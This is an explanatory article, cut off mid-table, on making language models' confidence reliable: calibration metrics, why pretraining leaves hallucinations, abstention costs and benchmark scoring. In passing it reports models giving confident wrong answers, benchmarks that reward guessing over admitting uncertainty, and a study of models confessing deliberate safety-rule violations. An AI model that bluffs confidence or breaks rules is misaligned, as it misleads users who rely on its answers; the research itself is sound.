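# Research directions for making language models' confidence reliable

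## What does it mean for a language model to know how sure it is?

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models. Many of their answers are right, but a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. Researchers call a plausible false statement from a model a hallucination. One response is to attach to each answer the model's confidence, which is a number or phrase for how likely the answer is to be correct. The model can state its confidence, or someone can compute it from the model's workings.

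In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek replied "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The paper gives the answer as the Production Guild of Great Britain.

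With a reliable confidence signal, the user would have seen something like 5% beside each of these names and gone to a search engine, or told the chatbot which industry the letters came from. The same user would have seen 99% beside the capital of France and accepted the answer. People do act on such signals. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found in experiments that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's".

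To say that a model knows how sure it is, then, means only that we can get a signal from it that rises and falls with the correctness of its answers. This leaves open whether the model has beliefs or feels doubt.

### Four places to read confidence from

Getting a confidence estimate from token probabilities takes the least computation, almost none beyond generating the answer. A token is a word or a piece of one, and before producing each token the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to 1, and use the largest as the confidence. Answers to open questions usually contain several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would penalise long answers, so researchers usually take the geometric mean (for n tokens, the nth root of the product).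 These methods need access to the probabilities, which companies often do not provide for their strongest models. A deeper problem, which *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) pointed out early, is that the probabilities apply to strings of words rather than to claims. If a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording may get a low probability even when the claim is very likely to be true.

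A model's output consistency is how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Measuring it requires only the ability to ask again. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked a model each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as its confidence, so seven matching answers out of ten count as 70%. Low consistency can be a useful warning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, to be given only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because he was born in autumn. However, ten answers take roughly ten times as much computation as one, and on open questions someone, usually another model, has to decide which differently worded answers agree. Consistent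 answers can also be wrong. A model that has absorbed a common error may repeat it ten times out of ten, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite several studies that found such confident errors.

One can also ask the model how sure it is. The answer may be a percentage or a hedge such as "probably". This adds only a few tokens and works with any model that writes text. But the percentage is generated text, and ordinary text prediction doesn't force it to match the model's success rate. Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages cluster on multiples of five. Some models also expressed confidence below 25% on questions with four options, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time. Hedges are easier for readers but vaguer. Annotators judged that an English hedge conveyed a range of probabilities about 23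 percentage points wide on average.

The remaining source is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while answering) and outputs a probability that the answer is right. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many questions with known answers, records the activations and whether each answer was correct, and trains the classifier on those records. A finished probe is fast and can pick up information that the model's answer doesn't express. However, building one requires a set of graded answers, and both building and using it require access to the model's internals. A probe may also fail on new kinds of question. Yona and colleagues point to a series of papers in which probes for truthfulness generalised poorly.

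### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the success rate. If a model is calibrated, answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

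A small example can show how the standard measures treat this. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives 90% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 30% to the other five, two of which are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

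ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here the gap is |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 in the upper bin and |0.4 − 0.3| = 0.1 in the lower bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, each of the four right answers adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 30%, each of the two right answers adds 0.49 and each of the three wrong ones adds 0.09. The total is 2.10, or 0.21 per answer.

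AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1.0 for a perfect one. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71.

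The table sets this model beside three other ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% to five answers, 30% to five | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| The same two groups, relabelled 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 25% to each right answer, 5% to each wrong one | 0.47 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

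The model that always gives 60% has a lower calibration error than the one that sorts its answers into a better and a worse group, but users need the sorting. Someone who keeps only the 90% group gets answers that are right four times in five, though they lose two right answers. A constant 60% gives them no way to choose between answers. The third row shows that poor calibration is often easy to repair. Given enough graded answers, one can check how often "90%" turns out right and relabel it. Relabelling doesn't change the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. In the last row, the numbers are absurd as probabilities, but a cut-off at 15% would separate right answers from wrong ones without a mistake.

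The Brier score responds to both qualities, and it has a further property that ECE lacks. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model reports r. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the reported probability r, and the squared term is smallest when r equals p. Reporting the true probability therefore gives the best (lowest) expected score, which is what makes a scoring rule proper. At p = 0.7, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

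Some reasonable-looking penalties don't favor honest confidence. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and the penalty is the plain distance between confidence and outcome, without the square. Reporting 70% then gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives only 0.30, so the model does better by exaggerating. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, as Lin and colleagues note of their own version of it. A model can bring it to zero by always reporting its average success rate. Whether a scoring rule is proper matters most when it is used as a reward in training.

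The ranking of the four sources on these measures differs between studies. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages and found that option-letter probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement, hedged wording and stated percentages. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also used multiple-choice questions, with 80 models, but found that hedged wording did better than both token probabilities and stated numbers. Much of this conflict may come from the method, since Tao, Dong and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole written response, whereas Terranova and colleagues used the probability of a single letter. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options in a check on a few mid-sized models, token probabilities also did worse than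 hedged wording, although both were very poorly calibrated (ECE of 0.54 and 0.49, respectively).

The prompt can determine whether a model's token probabilities or its stated confidence better predicts which answers are correct. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities. The average AUROC of those probabilities was 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The models' stated confidence in the same answers fell between the two, with an AUROC of 0.70. A report that one measure of confidence beats another therefore means little unless it gives the exact prompt.

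For small models, the gap between probes and stated confidence can be wide. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, right or wrong, while probes on the same questions reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model's confidence can be low for different reasons. The model may lack a fact that someone else could supply, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Or the question may not determine an answer, which is one form of aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more knowledge would not remove. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer if asked without saying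 which country.

Missing knowledge is a reason to search or abstain (decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know"), while an ambiguous question is a reason to ask what the user meant. A single confidence number does not show which problem is present. The PGGB question plausibly involves both, since four letters without context could abbreviate several names, and the chatbots also failed to produce the intended one.

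Agreement among repeated answers is especially likely to conflate different causes of variation. Answers vary when the model is guessing, when it reads an ambiguous question in several ways, and when a question has many right answers. For example, a model asked ten times to name any prime number below 208 could give ten different correct answers, for a consistency of 10%.

One way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart is to generate several clarifications of a question and check whether the answers differ between them. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) conclude from their own benchmarks that current methods separate the two only partially, because vague prompts, random sampling and multiple valid answers all affect the same signals. They treat the distinction as an approximate way of thinking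 about results. That seems right for open-ended questions, although the cause of the uncertainty is clear in a case like the missing country.

### Two papers from 2022

Much of this research goes back to two papers that appeared within a few months of each other. In May 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to state its confidence in words or percentages. They used arithmetic, where GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses differ so much from a person's that copying human expressions of doubt would not help. They measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type of addition or subtraction problem, then trained it to state that rate as its confidence for every problem of that type. These labels were crude, since "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence just because most two-digit multiplications are hard for the model.

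The trained model was then tested on unfamiliar problems with several correct answers, where its median accuracy was 65%, against 21% on the training problems. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, better than token probabilities (0.37) and a constant guess (0.34). On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155, no better than the constant guess (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104). Still, to the authors' knowledge, this was the first time a model had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language.

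Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed in July 2022 with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which studied two measures of confidence in models of up to 52 billion parameters. The first, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer it proposed is true or false. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved the results on short-answer tasks. The second, P(IK), for "I know", is a prediction, from the question alone, of whether the model knows the answer. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know".

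On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, its AUROC on other tasks varied widely, with 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion test where P(IK) was low for nearly everything. On arithmetic, P(IK) showed discrimination without calibration. Its Brier score was a mediocre 0.194, which fell to 0.042 when the training data also covered arithmetic and the other tasks. The same broader training raised the AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.853.

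"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tests whether P(IK) measures how hard a question is for anyone rather than what the particular model knows. It compares two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's.

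## How well can today's models tell what they know from what they do not?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove that pretraining leaves a model producing some false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true. Whether post-training can remove those errors depends on how well the model can recognise them, and researchers disagree about how well it can.

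### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

The proof compares two tasks: writing a text, and judging whether a given text is valid. It uses the model itself as the judge. Half of the test consists of valid texts from the same source as the training data, and half consists of plausible errors picked at random. The model counts as judging a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. If |V| is the number of valid texts, then

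error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all the texts above the cut-off and their total probability in the source.

For example, suppose a model has never encountered a certain person's date of birth and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model judges every date to be an error. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates and incorrect for the true one. Since the true date makes up half of the test, the error rate in judging is 1/2. Here |V|/|E| is 1/364 and δ is zero, so by the formula the model must write a wrong date at least 363 times in 364. The actual rate is 364 in 365.

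Pretraining pushes δ down, which matters because the result would be uninformative if δ were usually large. If the model gave the texts above the cut-off too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, which is what pretraining optimizes for. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It concerns how often the model produces certain texts, unlike the calibration discussed so far, which compares confidence with success.

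For facts like birthdays, the paper also ties the error rate to something one can count, the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a sample concern people who come up only once, then about 20% of further mentions would concern people who are not in the sample at all. A model that keeps supplying dates for such people as readily as its training text does will nearly always get them wrong. In full, with probability of at least 99%,

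error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the bound is about 18% for a hundred million examples but only 8% for one million. It cannot be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is at most about s.

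The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way. That answer is drawn at random and independently of the others, so no pattern can help predict it. The training data contain no errors, though they may contain many abstentions, and the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Real data break these assumptions, mostly in ways that give a model more chances to go wrong, such as false statements and varied wording. The paper cites an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely confirms the predicted relationship.

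Facts seen once do not account for every error. Country capitals appear so often that the bound on errors about them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles are also mentioned repeatedly, and models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be bad at storing such facts. They give an extreme case from the 1980s and 1990s, when common language models predicted each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and if both are equally common it will be wrong half the time.

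### What it costs to abstain

A program could avoid errors despite the bound by memorising every birthday in its training data and replying "I don't know" about everyone else. Its δ would be large, because dates appear far more often in the training text than in the program's answers, so the theorem would not apply to it. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and say that a model should be poorly calibrated in their sense by the end of its training. They attribute the persistence of hallucinations largely to tests that reward guessing, and propose a change in scoring.

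Yona and colleagues are more pessimistic. In May 2026 they conjectured that models may not be able to tell their true answers from their false ones well enough to withhold the false ones without also losing many true ones, a loss they call the utility tax. In their view, models have become more accurate mostly by storing more facts, and have improved little at recognising which facts they lack. The conjecture applies to models that answer from memory, without a search engine, and focuses on obscure questions, such as which American TV station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*.

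The main evidence is AUROC values, which cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) reached an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task by sampling several answers to each question and measuring how much their meanings differed. Savage and colleagues (2025) found that the best signal from GPT-4 on medical questions also reached 0.79. For biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, Kang and colleagues (2025) got only 0.68 to 0.72. These models are at least two years old, and newer ones may do better.

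To show the drawback of such values, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. They drew the confidence of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published results, and then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC was 0.71. Withholding the least confident answers until only 5% of all questions received a wrong answer also removed 52% of the right answers. The simulated model then answered about 36% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and left 59% unanswered. About one in eight of the answers it gave was wrong.

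At an AUROC of 0.85, achieving the same reduction in errors would mean discarding about 28% of the correct answers. According to Yona and colleagues, this loss becomes negligible (below 5%) only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher, far above the score of any method they found for questions that depend on knowledge.

The share of right answers lost depends on the target error rate. With the distributions used in the simulation, halving the errors to 12.5% would mean losing only about 20% of the right answers, because the least confident answers are dropped first and have the highest share of errors. The loss also depends on where the two distributions overlap, which AUROC does not show. Suppose a model gave zero confidence to four in five of its wrong answers and full confidence to everything else. Its AUROC would be 0.90, yet it could cut its errors from 25% to 5% without losing any right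 answers. Yona and colleagues make a related point, asking researchers to publish the whole curve of right answers against errors instead of a summary number.

They also point to results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions published by Haas and colleagues in 2025. Most leading models decline very few of the questions, so when they don't give a right answer, they usually give a wrong one. The models that decline more often make fewer errors but also give fewer right answers, and no model combines high accuracy with few errors. This fits the conjecture, but it would also happen if developers had trained their models to guess, as Kalai and colleagues believe. Test results show how a model responds to questions, and it may respond without making good use of the signals it has.

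The same ambiguity also affects their argument that longer reasoning before answering often increases hallucinations and makes abstention rarer. Longer reasoning could lead a model to settle on an answer that its first signals marked as doubtful. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence from an experiment that trained models to confess their misbehaviour. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model cannot report an error that it does not represent internally.

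### Is the truth already in the activations?

Others think the information is in the models but researchers have not yet learned to read it well. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) compared what three open models could express with what a probe could find in their activations. For each question, they counted how often a right candidate answer outranked a wrong one. The probes' rankings scored an average of 40% higher, in relative terms, than rankings based on the models' own token probabilities. In some cases, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

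This is good evidence that models store facts they fail to express. It is weaker evidence that they can tell when to abstain, because the ranking only compares answers to the same question. Suppose a probe gives the right and wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.8 on one question, and 0.3 and 0.2 on another. It ranks the right answer higher on both questions. But a model deciding which questions to answer must compare scores across questions, and the wrong answer at 0.8 outranks the right one at 0.3. Across all four pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, the AUROC is 0.75.

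Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that information about correctness is concentrated in the activations at the tokens that contain the answer, such as the name of a city, and that probes detect errors better when they read those tokens. But probes trained on one dataset did not generalise to others, so Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode truthfulness in several distinct ways rather than in a universal one. Yona and colleagues therefore cite the paper on both sides of the dispute.

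They reply to the optimists that better probes would help only if models represented truth in the same way across all the obscure facts people might ask about, which they doubt. Abstention seems to require less than that. If someone's birthday was not in a model's training data, no probe can find the date in the model, but a probe might still detect that the name is unfamiliar. Errors that the model has learned as firmly as facts are harder, since they may look the same as knowledge in the model's internal activations.

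Newer probe results have not settled whether the conjecture is true. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, probes on small chat models did no better than the signals that Yona and colleagues collected. To make a convincing case against the conjecture, probes would need to stay near 0.95 on obscure facts of kinds they were not trained on.

### AA-Omniscience and the newest models

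The best current data on how leading models handle the limits of their knowledge come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its benchmark asks factual questions that models must answer without tools. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, an AI agent writes the questions from reliable sources and people then review them. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Another model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

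The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so abstaining costs nothing and a wrong guess cancels a right answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate separately, as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, but it is easy to misread as the share of all questions. In the current results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 57% because that 12% is divided by the 21% of questions it did not get right. A model that got 20% right and 40% wrong would have a lower rate, 50%, despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers.

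A model can also easily achieve a low rate by refusing to answer, and one that declined every question would score zero. The two best results are from Google models, but the next lowest rate, 8%, is from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. On the first version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis at one point listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, first, at 1%.

Models have improved quickly on the benchmark since its launch in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported then that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The company later put the highest accuracy on the same questions at 57%. The current 79% comes from a harder set, because the company has removed questions that most models could answer. Models have certainly come to know more, as Yona and colleagues say.

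But some of the gains do not seem to come from extra knowledge. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 56% of the original questions right and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55%, according to Artificial Analysis. The older model's hallucination rate was 88%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, and the newer model's was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. So wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to about 23%, while right answers fell by only one point. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting wrong answers by that much would have lowered the share of right answers by about eight points. Either Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at picking which answers to withhold, or it had learned enough new facts to make up for the right answers it lost.

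Gemini 4 Carbon went much further, with a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Google made the model generally available on 10 November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). Three days later, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that this was the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis confirms the rate, listing Carbon at 4% with its medium reasoning setting. Only Voss reports the 45% minimum, and Carbon's own accuracy may be higher. It is unlikely to be above about 66%, because Carbon's net score would then exceed 64 and put it among the top three, which are all versions of Claude Fable 5.2.

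These limits are enough to work out how reliable Carbon's answers are. With accuracy A and hallucination rate h, and with partial answers counted as unanswered, the share of attempted questions that it gets right is

A ÷ (A + h × (1 − A))

When Carbon's accuracy across all questions was 45%, 95% of the answers it gave were correct, and when its accuracy was 66%, 98% were. For Claude Fable 5.2, the share was about 87%. Carbon gave wrong answers to only about 1% to 2% of all questions, but it left between a third and just over half of them without a full answer. Someone who can easily check answers may prefer Fable, which gets more questions right, while someone who cannot should prefer Carbon.

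This shows that a leading model can answer many hard questions from memory with very few errors. The upper right corner of the SimpleQA Verified plot is therefore no longer a good guide to what models can't achieve, although the two benchmarks use different questions. But the conjecture is about how many right answers Carbon withheld, which a normal run of the benchmark doesn't show. The table assumes that Carbon's accuracy is 45% and shows how much the result depends on what it would have said if it had been made to answer every question. The last column treats the answers it gave as high confidence and those it withheld as low confidence.

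| Share of its unanswered questions that Carbon would have got right | Right answers lost by abstaining | AUROC of the choice to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 0.95 |
| 40% | 32% | 0.81 |
| 65% | 43% | 0.73 |

All three rows would produce the same published results. In the first, Carbon has nearly solved the problem. In the other two, it makes very few errors but loses many right answers as a result.

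The last row is close to the worst plausible case because it is based on an assumed overall accuracy of 79% for Carbon, equal to that of the best model on the benchmark. Abstaining would then have cut Carbon's errors from 21% to 2%. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a cut that large would have lost about 70% of the right answers instead of 43%. If Carbon's accuracy is nearer 66%, it would have lost at most about 16% of its right answers. Carbon is therefore probably better than the simulated model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring how much better would require making Carbon answer the questions it declined and grading those answers.

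An experiment by Kalai and colleagues comes close to doing this with older models. In February 2026, while testing their proposed scoring, they had four models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice. If a model judged its two answers inconsistent, it abstained. Because the researchers had graded the original answers, their results show how many right answers this check removed. Gemini 3 Pro went from 71% right and 28% wrong to 61% right and 9% wrong, and GPT-5 from 49% right and 44% wrong to 42% right and 14% wrong. Both lost about 14% of their right answers and removed about two-thirds of their errors. In the simulation, removing that many errors would have meant losing more than a third of the right answers.

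The check worked less well for the other two models. Grok 4 lost 27% of its right answers for a similar reduction in errors. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 8%, but the check missed two-thirds of its wrong answers, presumably because the model made the same mistake twice. No model reached the 5% error target that Yona and colleagues set, and a stricter check would have discarded more right answers. All four models therefore lost right answers by abstaining, though two of them lost less than half of what the simulation suggests.

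## How could benchmarks reward honest uncertainty?

All four models in that experiment made fewer errors when they could abstain, but abstaining would have lowered their scores on most benchmarks. A benchmark that counts only right answers gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so abstaining lowers a model's score when it would have been right and doesn't raise it when it would have been wrong.

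### Why guessing wins

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p points from answering and zero from abstaining, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still has a higher expected score than an abstention whenever the search fails.

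Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short factual questions used in the experiment. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common such scoring is. Most came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where another model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably score only 3 or 4 because it is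 unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues do not accept this as a substitute. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero. Kalai and colleagues would usually prefer it to withhold those answers, since some users ignore low-confidence warnings.

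### Charging for errors

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

This is above zero exactly when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

So a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L ÷ (1 + L). The table gives this threshold for four penalties and the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

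| Penalty L | Threshold | 60% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |

If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering earns an average of 0.6 points when there is no penalty for errors and 0.2 points when the penalty is 1 point. When the penalty is 3 points, answering loses an average of 0.6 points, so the model should abstain.

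A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving no points for an error and partial credit of L ÷ (1 + L) for an abstention, where L is the penalty being replaced. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a credit of 0.75, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.6 points from answering and get 0.75 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiment because they consider its incentives easier to understand.

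The rule goes back at least to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should refuse to decide. Tests for people have also discouraged guessing in this way, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

A single penalty only tests whether a model's confidence falls on the correct side of one threshold. Using every threshold tests the confidence itself. Multiply all the scores by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, and suppose that a model with confidence c answers whenever c is above t. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

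∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2 = ½ [y − (c − y)²]

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, so a model does best on average by acting on its true probability of being right. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove this equivalence.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks first. Ravikumar's *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) re-scored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest accuracy, 42.7%, and GPT-4o was second. With a penalty of 1, GPT-4o fell to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. With a penalty of 2, o1-preview fell to fifth and Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first, despite answering only 5.7% of the questions correctly and declining 75%. A program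 that always abstained would have beaten all eight models at both penalties. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) similarly found that a model with 16% accuracy overtook one with 39% once the penalty passed 0.83.

These rankings are hard to interpret because nobody had told the models about the penalty. GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions, but it might have declined many of them if it had been told that errors would lose points.

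### Telling the model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, where each test question includes the scoring rules for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. For a threshold of 75%, they instruct the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and tell it that an abstention will count as 75% correct. For a threshold of zero, they instruct it never to abstain.

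One advantage of stating the penalty for wrong answers is that developers do not have to agree on how bad an error is. A made-up meaning for an abbreviation does little harm compared with a made-up weight limit for a lift, and OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Developers could reasonably complain that a hidden penalty was the wrong one, but a stated penalty can be fair even if it is arbitrary, as in an exam.

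Open rubrics also let one model score best at every penalty, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini never to abstain on SimpleQA, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. The comparison also shows how accurate the model's withheld answers were, a measurement that is missing for Gemini 4 Carbon. If the instruction didn't change the answers GPT-5-mini already gave, abstaining had removed 73% of its errors and 27% of its right answers, and only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

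In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose adding these instructions to established benchmarks rather than publishing another hallucination test. They argue that one new test could stop models from beginning too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But abstaining lowers a model's score on every test that counts only right answers, so a developer whose model does well on one hallucination test may see it do worse on dozens of others. The paper also cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reported that researchers had been slow to accept hallucination benchmarks.

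This argument is strongest if developers choose models mainly by their average accuracy. A single hallucination test could still matter if customers considered its results.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether a method that reduces hallucinations would look better under open rubrics than under ordinary scoring. They used the consistency check, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. The four models answered every question with and without the rubric, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Each cell below shows the score for the model alone on the left and with the check on the right.

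| Model | Rubric not stated, no penalty | Rubric not stated, penalty 1 | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
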